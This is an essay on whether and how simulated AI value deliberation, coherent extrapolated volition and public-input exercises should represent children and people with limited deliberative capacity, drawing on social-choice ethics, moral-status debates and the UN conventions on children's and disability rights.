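# Representing children and people with limited deliberative capacity in AI value deliberation

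## Simulated deliberation over AI values and the people it leaves out

In simulated deliberation, AI models play people who discuss a question and reach a joint view. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed or tested it as a way to choose an AI system's values. The questions include whether a chatbot should tell a racist joke, how it should answer someone who asks about abortion, and which lines of scientific research an advanced system should pursue. People with the same facts still disagree about these questions because they care about different things. For now, the companies that build the systems mostly settle them alone, by having their staff write a content policy and train the model to follow it.

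Simulated deliberation imitates a mini-public, a small group of randomly selected citizens who study a question, listen to each other and come to a decision. Newborns and some adults with very severe intellectual disabilities cannot do this. A six-year-old or a person with dementia can do it for some questions but not others. All these people will live with the resulting AI systems too, so whoever designs the simulation has to decide whether and how to include them.

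### One run, step by step

The most detailed proposal is what Jan Leike called simulated deliberative democracy in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (March 2023). Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time but presented the idea as his own, not as company policy.

To simulate deliberation, researchers first collect questions on which a chatbot's answer is open to dispute, then hire people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them. Each participant writes a page or two about what shapes their opinions, such as upbringing, political leanings and firm moral convictions. Leike prefers such a text to demographic labels because people of the same age, sex and income often hold quite different views. The participants discuss the questions, using an AI assistant to look things up and explain them, and the researchers record everything.

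The researchers then fine-tune a language model on the recordings, continuing its training until it can produce the kind of contribution a person would make, given that person's background text. They can check the result by asking participants how well their simulated version represents them, or by holding a real mini-public on the same question and comparing its decision with the simulated one. Leike considers the second test better but more expensive.

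For a new question, the researchers run several copies of the model, each with a different background text, and let them argue. To combine the results, the copies can talk until they find a compromise, or they can vote. An ordinary vote tends to neglect minorities with strong views, so Leike also considers quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes on an issue uses *n*² credits from a fixed budget. This lets a minority concentrate its credits on the issues where it has the most at stake. The researchers then repeat the run with different background texts to see how much the answer depends on them.

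Simulated deliberation is attractive because a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, while an AI company may face millions of small value questions. Leike imagines a button beneath each chatbot answer that lets a user object and starts a simulated mini-public within minutes. People would still make the important decisions.

This process excludes people with limited deliberative capacity early on, because participants have to write a short autobiography and then take part in a discussion. A later condition is stricter. Leike wants researchers to keep checking the simulation's results against real people so that it doesn't drift, and notes that this works only if the background text belongs to someone who could actually deliberate. Yet Leike also counts it as a strength that the process can produce the perspective of subgroups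 with no living members. These two points conflict. Anyone can prompt a model to play a two-year-old, but researchers can't check the output against a real two-year-old's deliberation, because none exists.

### Other versions

Leike offered the scheme as a practical step towards a much older proposal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined the term as what humankind would wish for if people had more knowledge, could think more quickly, were "more the people we wished we were" and had matured further in each other's company, in so far as those wishes agree. He intended it as the starting goal for a superintelligent AI. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Although Fred's decision is box A, his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is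 box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolation repeats this for everything that a person might learn or reconsider. Coherence is the rule for combining the extrapolated wishes of different people, under which the AI acts where many wishes strongly agree and few strongly oppose. Strength counts as well as numbers, so a firm wish of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and confused wish of 60%.

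Idealisation means changing a simulated person so that they know more, reason better or have longer to reflect. Leike's scheme does little of this, because it simulates people as they are, and its values change only when researchers record a new round of human deliberation.

Coherent extrapolated volition explicitly includes young children. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, starts from all living humans, including "very young children", partly because including everyone alive is easy to agree on. Deciding how to extrapolate a child's volition is harder. Yudkowsky measures an extrapolation's distance by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today, and thinks that someone helping a friend should stop where the friend would no longer readily agree. He mentions parents and children as an exception that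 society recognises, and calls such exceptions dangerous. A newborn cannot readily agree to anything, so every extrapolation from a newborn is long.

Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, kept closer to people's present opinions and asked what makes a model a good stand-in. Their test case was a written search for consensus. Three to five people each type an opinion on a question such as a universal basic income, a mediating AI model drafts a joint statement, each person types a critique, and the mediator revises the draft. The researchers trained language models to supply a participant's opinions and critiques. They argue that a stand-in need not reproduce a person's every word. It has to leave the outcome as good for everyone as it would have been had the person taken part. In symbols, the failure of a stand-in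 is

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\; L\big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\tilde\pi,\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\big)$$

where π\* is how the real participants behave, π̃ is the same group with models substituted, τ is the decision procedure, *f* gives the likely outcomes ω, *Q* scores an outcome for each participant, and *L* measures the gap between the two sets of scores. A small value means a good representative.

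This standard is sensible for an adult who could have taken part but did not. It fails for a baby, who would contribute nothing to a typed discussion, because a model that also contributed nothing would score perfectly. The standard preserves whatever result a person would have got by taking part, even if the procedure serves that person badly.

The most recent version comes from *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent interviewed each person about a question of AI safety policy, then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents. A separate model redrafted the policy after each round. In an experiment, 746 people tried this process and two others, each time dividing a budget among four priorities. On a ten-point scale, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when they sent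 an agent, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and then wrote the policy.

Another experiment by Anthis and colleagues is more relevant to people who cannot instruct an agent. In 5,947 discussions on behalf of simulated people, they measured each person's influence as the overlap between the budget that person wanted and the one the group adopted. If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group adopts 25 for each, the overlap is 80 out of 100. Influence rose when the person had told the agent to write longer messages, cooperate less, or state exact figures. The researchers worry that adversarial users could exploit this. The effect probably also disadvantages anyone who gives an agent no instructions or only vague ones, though the experiment did not study such people separately.

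Rountree and Gastil (2026), in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, make much weaker claims for the method. They want simulations "to support rather than replace human judgment", for instance in training people to chair citizens' discussions. In their sample discussion, about mental health in schools, ChatGPT invented the participants, including a high-school student who wants counsellors with some understanding of pupils' cultures. The request is plausible, and it can do little harm as a prompt for a meeting that includes real pupils, but it is very weak evidence of what pupils want.

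### Whom the existing exercises recruited

Most public input on AI values so far has come from adults whom survey companies and online platforms can reach. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot through Polis, an open-source website for large online discussions. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. In their paper on the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that such a process rests on subjective decisions and that "the public" is a disputed notion. One of those decisions in this project was to invite only adults.

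The Collective Intelligence Project's 2023 *Alignment Assemblies* included a pilot with people from the White House's Summit for Democracy. Another pilot, run with OpenAI, asked which language model risks the American public wants measured. In 2025, OpenAI ran its own collective alignment survey, in which just over 1,000 people from multiple countries ranked alternative answers from its models.

Researchers recruited participants for the research prototypes in much the same way. Anthis and colleagues used Prolific, a website for paid research studies that admits only people aged 18 or over. They set quotas so that the sample matched the United States in age, gender, race or ethnicity and political affiliation, but the age quota covered only adults. Jarrett and colleagues used data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, who typed opinions and critiques on three questions in a session of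 about an hour.

A study like this can exclude people with cognitive impairments without having a rule against them. Everyone in the Prolific experiment had to give informed consent, follow a fast exchange with AI agents and pass an attention check. Of the 814 people who finished, 68 failed the check, and the researchers dropped their answers. Attention checks are meant to catch careless respondents, but they also catch careful people who misread the instruction. One participant who passed still found it difficult to keep up with "the AI bots". The researchers say that later studies should reach people who do not use survey platforms.

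Public exercises are only one source of a model's values. Companies also train models on the ratings of paid annotators, who compare alternative answers. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed public documents on six model families from five companies and found only limited detail on how the companies select and train annotators. Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing whether any annotators have a cognitive impairment.

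### Three forms of representation

A person who cannot join a deliberation may still figure in it as a simulated participant, through a proxy, or as a weighed interest.

A simulated participant is a model that speaks as a given person or as a member of a given group. A teacher does something similar when colleagues rehearse a difficult lesson and the teacher plays a pupil, saying "I don't get it, and I'm bored". Leike's copies are simulated participants. Jarrett and colleagues call their models representatives, but these are also simulated participants because they are trained to write what the person would have written.

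A proxy takes part on someone else's behalf while speaking as themselves. For example, a mother is a proxy when she tells a nurse that her three-year-old panics at needles and asks for numbing cream. Parents, guardians and advocates can be proxies. An AI agent like those Anthis and colleagues built can also be one, but it first has to learn from somebody what to argue for.

A person has a weighed interest when the other participants take that person's good into account without anyone speaking as the person or for them. For example, neighbours might agree to stop drilling at seven because there is a baby upstairs. In the Arbital document, animals have a weighed interest. Their wishes are left out of the extrapolation, and their welfare counts to the extent that extrapolated humans care about it. The same document gives very young children an extrapolated wish of their own, so one procedure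 can use different forms of representation for different beings.

The forms of representation can fail in different ways. A simulated child may say things no child would say. A mother may mistake her own wishes for her son's, and neighbours may forget about the baby.

### Four groups, and why capacity belongs to a decision

Deliberative capacity is the ability to form a view on a question, give reasons for it and revise it after hearing others. People lack it in such different ways that grouping them into a single category doesn't help someone designing a deliberation.

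Some people, such as newborns, have no opinion about how an AI system should behave. The same is true of people with what the philosophers David Wasserman and Jeff McMahan call radical cognitive limitation, a lack of self-consciousness and practical reason that no assistance can remedy. A researcher can still find out what comforts or distresses people in both groups.

Others have definite preferences but little language. For example, a toddler pushes away a talking toy, or a man who has never spoken relaxes with one carer and turns away from another. Someone who knows them well can infer a good deal from this behaviour, but anyone who treats dislike of a voice as a view on AI companions is adding their own interpretation.

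Many more people can form a view if they get help. A ten-year-old may have plenty to say about whether a chatbot should pretend to be a friend, once an adult has explained what the chatbot is. An adult with Down's syndrome may need pictures, short sentences, more time and a supporter they trust. Simulating these people without asking them means guessing at views they could have expressed themselves.

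Most people with dementia once had full capacity, so they have a record that the other groups lack, made up of decades of votes, letters, religious practice and remarks to their children. That record may conflict with what they want now. A woman who guarded her privacy all her life may now be happiest with a device that listens to her all day. Whoever designs a procedure to represent her has to decide whether it should represent her earlier values or her current wishes.

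A person's capacity to deliberate depends on the decision, the time and the support available. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity in relation to a particular matter, and age or diagnosis alone is not enough to establish this. A ten-year-old who can discuss chatbot friends probably has no view on whether companies should publish their models' weights. A man with moderate dementia may be able to follow a question about care robots in the morning but not by evening. In a scheme like Leike's, which uses one background text for thousands of questions, a designer who sorts people only once, by age or diagnosis, will put many of them in the wrong group for many of the questions.

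## Deciding whether children and people with cognitive impairments count

Before deciding how to represent a newborn or a man with dementia, a designer has to decide whether the procedure should count them at all. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the question of standing, or whose views are included. It is one of three decisions facing anyone who wants an AI system to follow the combined views of society. The others are measurement (finding out what those views are) and aggregation (combining them into one). According to Baum, writers on AI ethics have concentrated on measurement, while social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, have concentrated on aggregation.

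Nobody can ask a six-month-old how a chatbot should behave, but that is a problem of measurement and doesn't justify denying the baby standing. When discussing people who are not yet born, Baum separates the question of whether they count from the question of how an AI system could learn their values. Baum defines standing as having one's ethical views included, which doesn't quite fit a baby, who has none. For standing to benefit a baby, it has to mean that the procedure must count a person's views or their interests.

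### Why the procedure cannot decide for itself

Baum argues that a designer can't avoid the question by letting the participants decide who else should join, because somebody still has to choose the participants who make that decision. In the United States and other countries, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. A group that wants to settle its own membership by vote needs to know first who may vote, which political theorists call the boundary problem.

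Designers grant standing to someone even if they never think about it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it, so those users had standing, and they soon taught it to be obscene. Baum also describes a driverless car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. Driving faster saves them time, but everyone else breathes the extra pollution. People outside the car, including a seven-year-old who plays in the street, have no influence on its speed.

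Yudkowsky concedes the point for coherent extrapolated volition: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He thinks different reasonable starting points might lead to different results, each looking best by its own standard. If so, nobody can rely on the process to correct a bad choice of starting members.

People included at the start could still be excluded later. Yudkowsky accepts that 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and he declines to rule this out in advance because he considers tampering with the process more dangerous. Still, the threatened 20% would have their extrapolated wishes counted in that vote, unlike people the designer left out from the start.

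### Whether parents' standing is enough

Children are by far the largest group at stake. Baum points out that about a quarter of the world's population, roughly two billion people, is under 15. Elections exclude children on the grounds that they lack the intellectual and moral capacity to judge candidates. Baum thinks excluding them from an AI system's values is arguably unfair in itself and could also skew the result. For example, young people tend to be more accepting of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people, which would matter for a chatbot on social media or a robot that enforces proper behaviour in public.

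Baum suggests that excluding children may not have major consequences as long as their parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children's success, both privately and through governments and community groups. Baum worries more about future generations, since people tend to value the distant future less than the present.

For many questions this is right. A baby's parents have good reason to want a medical chatbot to give the correct dose of paracetamol. But Baum's own example shows that the argument fails when young and older people disagree. If they differ about gay and transgender people, giving standing only to parents puts the older view into the system. A 14-year-old who asks a chatbot about being gay may want to keep the conversation private from the parents whose standing is supposed to cover him. Some parents also neglect their children, and adults with severe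 intellectual disabilities may outlive their parents.

How much this matters depends on why the designer consults the public. One reason, which Baum calls procedural, is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and this applies to children as much as to adults. Another is that a crowd may judge better than a few individuals. This is a reason to include a ten-year-old who knows how classmates use chatbots, but not a newborn, who has no information to add. A company that defends its consultation as fair is therefore committed to including more people than one that only wants good answers.

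### Four reasons for including the powerless

On Arbital, Yudkowsky asks why the extrapolation should include very young children, uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, and any frozen patients whom future doctors could revive. None of them can currently vote for or against anything. He gives four reasons to include them anyway.

His first reason is that ignoring the wishes of powerless living people seems like something a jerk would do, much more so than ignoring the wishes of the dead. He also points out that these people will be present in the future that the AI shapes. Both reasons concern the child, because they depend on how others should treat the child and what the child stands to gain or lose.

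The remaining reasons concern other people. Relatives might take offence if the procedure left the child out, and including everyone alive keeps the boundary simple. Yudkowsky calls this boundary a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out.

Reasons for counting children that depend on other people's interests may not cover an abandoned baby, who has no relatives to offend. Simplicity is no more dependable a reason, because several boundaries are simple. In a comment beneath the Arbital article, one reader lists alternatives such as every human who has ever lived and every creature that anyone could plausibly extrapolate, and doubts that any of them is a strong Schelling point. Counting only adults would also be simple, and most countries already do this in elections.

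A newborn may live with AI systems for eighty years or more, which is a strong reason to include the child. That reason is weaker for a woman in the last months of dementia, although she may spend those months with a care robot. Only the appeal to decency applies equally to both, and Yudkowsky offers it as an intuition, without argument.

### Leaving the decision to idealised adults

The boundary is hardest to draw for what some philosophers call "marginal persons": embryos, fetuses, brain-dead people, people in a permanent vegetative state and people with severe dementia. One option is to start the extrapolation with living adults and let their idealised selves decide whom to add. This is attractive because there are relatively few marginal persons, so the exact boundary may hardly change the result. But starting only with adults also leaves out the world's two billion children, who are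 too numerous for that argument to apply.

The delegation argument is a better defence of this option. If adults ought to care about babies, idealised adults will recognise this and want the AI to protect babies, who then get protection without having any standing of their own. If idealised adults still don't care after reflection, then according to this argument adults never had such a duty. On Arbital, Yudkowsky makes the same case about other mammals. He adds that including mammals from the start might make a mistake permanent, and that extrapolated animals might have very strange preferences.

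Yudkowsky also sees that this reasoning proves too much, because the people who build the AI could use it to justify extrapolating only themselves. They could argue that their idealised selves will consult everyone else if that is the right thing to do. He replies that other humans, unlike animals, can sponsor the project, tolerate it or get angry at people who try to take over the world. Newborns can't do any of these things either, so his test would leave them out too, and he needs separate reasons for including them.

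Even if idealised adults are kind, the rule for combining their wishes may prevent their kindness from having any effect. Coherent extrapolated volition requires broad agreement. Suppose, as a simple version of this, that any change needs the support of 90 adults in 100. If 85 want to protect people in vegetative states and 15 object, the 15 can keep those people out. If the designer had included them at the start, the same rule would protect them, because removing them would also take 90 votes.

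Since strong wishes count for more, a few passionate advocates might still prevail, but they would have to use some of their own influence to do it. On Arbital, Yudkowsky says that people who want to protect animals should use part of their own share of influence to do so, because others may not agree that animals deserve protection from the outset. If children had no standing, parents and carers would likewise have to use some of their influence to protect them, while adults without dependants could use all of theirs for their own concerns.

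Critics of extrapolating only humans' values have compared it to extrapolating only the values of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI, or only those of men. Hardly anyone would accept either scheme, even if told that an idealised chief executive might be generous. Everyone else's interests would count only as much as the chief executive cared about them, and nobody could be sure how much that would be. These critics were concerned with animals and possible digital minds, but the comparison also applies to a scheme that leaves out babies.

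This criticism seems too harsh when applied to babies, because adults usually love children. Most adults have been close to a child and all were once children, whereas a chief executive has never met most of the people their decisions affect. Excluding babies also differs from men excluding women, because women could have spoken for themselves and babies have no opinions to express.

James Mill argued in his *Essay on Government* (1820) that elections could leave out children because their interests were bound up with those of their parents, and he made the same argument about women and their fathers or husbands. Most men loved women, but husbands and wives could still have opposed interests, for example over who controlled the wife's property. Parents and children can also have opposed interests, for example over whether a chatbot should report a teenager's conversations.

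Some people also receive much less affection than others. Most strangers warm to a baby, but many have treated people with intellectual disabilities with fear or contempt. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, whom the state had classed as feeble-minded, against her will. Someone who favours delegation can reply that idealised judges would have known better. Perhaps they would, but nobody can check this in advance, and the reply doesn't work for a scheme like Leike's, which simulates adults more or less as they are. The comparison with the chief executive therefore applies most strongly to a disabled adult whom few people know, and least to a well-loved baby.

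### How contract and discourse theories draw the circle

Political philosophers faced the same problem long before anyone proposed simulating a deliberation. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their wealth, talents or social position. He called this imaginary situation the original position. Because the participants do not know where they will end up, they have a selfish reason to protect whoever is worst off.

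Rawls assumed, however, that everyone was a fully cooperating member of society with capacities in the normal range, and he postponed the question of severe disability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* points out, this left out even people with physical disabilities. But Rawls thought that infants' undeveloped capacity for a sense of justice was enough to give them basic rights, which parents or guardians normally exercise for them.

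Participants in the original position do not know whether they are rich or poor, but they do know that they are not severely disabled, so they have no selfish reason to protect people who are. A designer who borrows the idea can change this by telling simulated adults that they might turn out to be anyone the decision affects.

Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, made a deeper objection in *Love's Labor* (1999). Nobody cooperates fully over a complete life, because everyone begins dependent on others, most people become dependent again through illness or old age, and some remain dependent throughout. Whoever looks after them, usually a woman, cannot pursue her own interests on equal terms with people who have no such duties. A theory that treats dependence as an exception therefore neglects carers as well as the people they care for. Simulated deliberation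 can repeat the mistake. A father who can't leave his disabled son for an hour will miss an hour-long research session, so his views will be missing from the recordings used to train the model.

Jürgen Habermas held in his discourse ethics that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as participants in a free and reasoned discussion. Babies are affected by norms but cannot take part in such a discussion. Read strictly, the test might mean that no norm affecting babies is ever valid, which would make the test useless. The obvious fix is to let someone else argue in their place, much as the philosopher Thomas Scanlon would give a trustee to a person who cannot reason about principles. Babies then still count, but the agreement that makes the norm valid is no longer their own.

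The principle of all affected interests holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some influence over it, whether or not they can take part in a discussion. The values of widely used AI systems affect almost everyone, so babies and people with severe impairments have a claim under this principle. But a newborn cannot use a vote, so the designer has to work out what the influence should consist of. The principle also covers animals and people who are not yet born, so a designer who relies on it to include babies needs a further reason to leave out dogs.

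### Moral status and having a say

A being has moral status if others must take its good into account for its own sake. Having a say means having some influence over a decision. A tourist has the same moral status as the citizens of the country she visits, but she cannot vote in its elections. A designer can likewise refuse to simulate a baby's vote without thinking the baby matters any less.

A person can have a say without controlling what happens to them. In 2004, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if an AI treated infants and people with Alzheimer's disease according to their own extrapolated wishes. He feared that some of them might lack the moral and social complexity to want what other people would call rescue. He therefore preferred that the combined wish of humanity determine what happens to them, though he admitted that a later civilisation might condemn him for it.

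Philosophers disagree about whether people with radical cognitive limitation have the same moral status as everyone else. Few doubt that people with mild or moderate disabilities do. Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan tie moral status to psychological capacities, such as being aware of oneself as someone with a past and a future. On this view, a human being who lacks these capacities has no higher status than an animal with similar abilities. McMahan would reduce the gap in how we treat the two mostly by treating animals better.

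Kittay and others answer that they are more certain that experimenting on a person with cognitive impairments would be terribly wrong than they are of any argument against that view. Some philosophers argue that such people have equal status because they belong to a species whose members can normally reason, or because they were born to human parents. McMahan objects that what some individuals can do cannot settle how to treat others who can't.

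There are also intermediate positions. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper on the moral claims of possible conscious machines, describes Shelly Kagan's view that a subject's degree of moral status should affect how much a given interest counts. Two people in equal pain could then have unequal claims to relief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is little prospect of consensus.

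A designer can't wait for one. The same entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a strong presumption that every human being has full moral status, because people tend to underestimate what those with cognitive abnormalities can do, and because wrongly denying someone full status does them terrible harm. It adds that people who at first seem unable to communicate often develop when others treat them as members of the same moral community. Kittay sees no reason to assume that anyone has a radical cognitive limitation. McMahan thinks it very likely that some people do, but even if he is right, it is extremely difficult to tell who they are.

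The presumption is a good reason to grant standing to people who are already born, at least by counting their interests. If a procedure counts the comfort of a man who turns out to feel nothing, the other participants lose a little influence, whereas a man who is in pain and cannot say so has no way to correct a procedure that ignores him. The presumption does not settle the case of embryos, because people disagree about whether an embryo is a human being in the relevant sense.

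## What the two UN conventions require

Nearly every government has promised by treaty to listen to children and to treat disabled people as equals before the law. The treaties are the Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) and the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006). The most relevant article in both is Article 12.

Treaties bind states, so neither convention directly obliges an AI company to consult anyone. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has signed both but ratified neither. For each convention, a committee of independent experts publishes "general comments" interpreting its articles. Courts and governments often rely on these comments but don't have to follow them. In 2021 the committee on children's rights asked states to ensure that digital service providers engage with children and consider their views when developing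 products, so a company could acquire such a duty through national law. Designers without a legal duty can still learn from the comments, because both committees have thought hard about how to hear people who are usually ignored in meetings and courts.

### The right of the child to be heard

Under Article 12 of the children's convention, a child "capable of forming his or her own views" may express them freely in all matters affecting the child. Adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. Under the article's second paragraph, children must also have the opportunity to be heard in judicial and administrative proceedings, directly or through a representative.

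The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, in its *General comment No. 12* (2009), reads the phrase "capable of forming" views as placing a duty on the state. Officials must presume that a child can form a view, and the child doesn't have to prove it first. There is no minimum age, and the committee discourages states from introducing one. Children need enough understanding to form a view on the matter, but they don't need to know everything about it. Very young children show what they want through play, body language, facial expressions and drawing, and the committee expects adults to respect these too. For example, a three-year-old who keeps shutting a talking toy in a cupboard has expressed a view about the toy, but not about how its manufacturer handles personal data.

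The convention's drafters rejected a list of topics on which children could speak and chose "all matters affecting the child". They included "affecting" to make clear that they were not giving children a general political mandate. Whether a chatbot should pretend to be a child's friend falls easily within the phrase, but whether companies should publish their models' weights affects children only as it affects everyone. The committee favours a wide reading and asks states to listen to children wherever their perspective could improve the solution. When a decision affects many children, it wants decision-makers to hear some of them, even if nobody can say exactly which children the decision will affect. On this reading, most questions about a general-purpose chatbot qualify, since children use chatbots.

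"Due weight" is harder to apply. The committee says age alone cannot determine how much a child's view counts, because children of the same age differ in experience, information and support. Adults should judge each child's maturity, meaning the ability to understand and assess the implications of the particular matter. If a child can form a reasonable and independent view, it must be a significant factor in the decision, but the child has no veto. The committee admits that maturity is harder to assess when children speak as a group, but says adults should still hear them. A designer who uses a model to simulate "children aged eight to ten" has no individual child to assess.

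The rules on representatives apply to courts and public authorities, not to a company's simulated deliberation, but they are still the closest guide to what a child's proxy should do. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child recommends hearing the child directly wherever possible and normally lets the child choose how to be heard. It warns that parents, the most obvious representatives, may have a conflict of interest. A representative must convey the child's views correctly and represent only the child's interests.

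These two duties can conflict. Suppose a nine-year-old wants a chatbot to keep her secrets from her parents, and her advocate thinks this would be dangerous. An advocate who argues only for what is good for her has not conveyed her view. The safest course is for the advocate to report what she wants first, and then give a separate personal opinion about what would be good for her.

### Best interests and evolving capacities

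Article 3 of the children's convention makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. The committee considers this compatible with the right to be heard in Article 12, which it treats as the method for achieving the goal in Article 3. On this reading, adults cannot work out what is best for children without listening to them.

This is convincing as a rule about the order of steps, but it doesn't remove the conflict when a 12-year-old wants something harmful. Adults may then decide against the child, provided they have listened and can explain why. Weighing people's interests is therefore not enough when they can form a view on the question themselves. Other participants may care a great deal about ten-year-olds and still get their interests wrong because they never asked them. Newborns have no view on most questions about AI, so their protection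 comes almost entirely from Article 3.

Article 5 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child recognises the right and duty of parents to guide a child in a way that fits the child's evolving capacities. According to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, this guidance should at first make up for what the child doesn't know, then turn into reminders and advice, and eventually become a conversation between equals. These changes don't happen at a fixed age.

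However, a fixed age may give children additional rights. The committee welcomes laws that let children above a certain age consent to medical treatment without an individual assessment, as long as a younger child's informed view is still given due weight. It also wants children of any age to be able to get confidential medical advice without parental consent when their safety or well-being requires it, for example when there is violence at home. That bears directly on whether a chatbot should tell parents what a teenager has asked.

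Because of children's evolving capacities, a simulation also needs new background texts from them more often than from adults, who seldom change as fast. A text that a girl dictates at nine will misrepresent her at twelve, even if it was accurate at first.

### Lundy's four elements as a checklist

In *'Voice' is not enough* (2007), Laura Lundy, a professor of education law and children's rights at Queen's University Belfast, argued that phrases such as "pupil voice" describe only part of Article 12. Adults can let children talk without listening to them. Lundy divided the obligation into space, voice, audience and influence. In *A children's rights-based approach to involving children in decision making* (2013), Welty and Lundy turned these four elements into questions organisations can ask themselves.

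Space is a safe opportunity to form and express a view. Organisations should ask children which matters are important to them and whether they want to take part, and should include children who are not articulate or literate. Simulations provide this poorly, because the designer chooses the questions and a simulated child cannot decline to take part. Leike's proposed button, which lets a user object to a chatbot's answer, would be an improvement if children could find and understand it. But pressing it would only start a discussion among simulated adults unless the designer had included children.

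Children have a voice when they get the help and information they need to form a view and can express it in a way that suits them. Their right to express a view doesn't depend on its maturity. A scheme that begins by asking participants to write a page or two about their lives doesn't meet this standard for most six-year-olds. They might manage if they could talk to an adult, draw, or show what they mean with toys, but someone would then have to put what they expressed into writing without improving it.

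A simulation could give children's views a better audience than many school councils do. Welty and Lundy ask whether those views reach an identifiable person or body with a responsibility to listen and the power to decide. Pupils can spend a year asking for better toilets without meeting anyone who controls the budget. If the result of a deliberation goes straight into a model's training, few steps separate the children's opinions from the decision. The company would still have to name someone who must read what the children said, because a simulated panel cannot take responsibility.

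Influence means that decision-makers take the view seriously and act on it where appropriate. Nobody can guarantee this, so Welty and Lundy recommend telling children what the decision was, how their views affected it and why. Unlike a meeting, a simulated deliberation can be repeated under the same conditions, so researchers could run it many times with and without a child's contribution and compare the results. If the contribution came from a real child, they could then tell the child what difference it made.

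### Whether a simulated child can satisfy the right

Suppose a ten-year-old called Amina talks to an AI agent like the ones Anthis and colleagues built. She agrees to let it speak for her, hears afterwards what it said, and corrects a mistake. The agent is a proxy she chose to convey her own view. The committee had human representatives in mind in 2009, but its reasons for allowing them seem to cover this agent too, if it reports her view accurately.

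When a researcher simply instructs a model to play a ten-year-old girl from Leeds, no child forms the view, decides to express it or can object to it. The simulated child can say only what the model's training and instructions lead it to say. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child says that children have the right to express their own views "and not the views of others". It treats telling children what they can say as manipulation, which cannot count as implementing Article 12.

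Using a model in Amina's place would violate her right to be heard even if it predicted her opinion perfectly. The other participants would know what she thinks, but nobody would have explained the question to her, given her the chance to refuse, or told her how her answer was used. Similarly, a court that could predict a defendant's testimony would still have to let the defendant speak. The prediction would, however, give adults information they need to make a better decision, which is one of the committee's reasons for listening to children.

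The best argument for inventing children to consult is that an AI company can't question two billion real ones about millions of small decisions. Governments can't either, and the committee welcomes youth parliaments and children's councils even though only a few children can sit on them. It wants these to be one method among many. Their members are real children who can surprise the adults, so the problem of scale is a good reason to hear a sample of children but not to invent them.

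A mixed scheme is easier to defend. Researchers could record children discussing the main questions, train a model on the recordings, and, until the next round, use it to extend what the children said to minor questions they weren't asked. The committee describes participation as a process and not a one-off event, so the children would have to come back regularly, see how the researchers had interpreted them, and be able to challenge that interpretation. This use of simulation is modest, but it becomes a pretext for not consulting children if the next round never takes place.

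Simulated children can also help adults prepare to consult real children. The committee says adults need training in listening to children and working with them. A facilitator could rehearse with a simulated eight-year-old and discover that her explanation of a language model is too long, or that her questions are leading. The rehearsal does harm only if the company reports it as a consultation.

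### Legal capacity and support

In many countries a court can take away a disabled adult's power to sign a contract, marry or vote, and appoint a guardian to make decisions instead. The disability convention responds to this practice in Article 12, which recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all areas of life.

Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and to exercise them, for instance to own a flat and to sell it. Mental capacity is a person's skill at making decisions, which varies between people and with circumstances. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities holds in *General comment No. 1* (2014) that limited mental capacity never justifies taking away legal capacity. It rejects three common grounds for doing so: a diagnosis, a decision that others think bad, and a functional test of whether the person can understand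 and weigh the relevant information. The committee objects to the functional test because states apply it in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and because it rests on the assumption that the inner workings of the mind can be measured.

A designer who admits people to a deliberation only if they can follow the question applies a functional test. An attention check like the one Anthis and colleagues used is, in effect, also a functional test. The committee also says that decision-making ability cannot justify excluding anyone from voting, standing for election or serving on a jury. A mini-public resembles a jury closely enough that a government running one would struggle to explain why the principle didn't apply.

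The committee wants states to support people instead of testing them. In supported decision-making, a disabled person might choose a trusted friend to help with certain decisions, use pictures or sign language, or write down in advance what they want if they later become unable to communicate. Support must be available however much a person needs, even if only a few people understand how they communicate. The person can refuse support or change supporters at any time, and others must be able to challenge a supporter who ignores the person's wishes. Safeguards should protect people against fear, deception and manipulation but leave them free to take risks and make mistakes.

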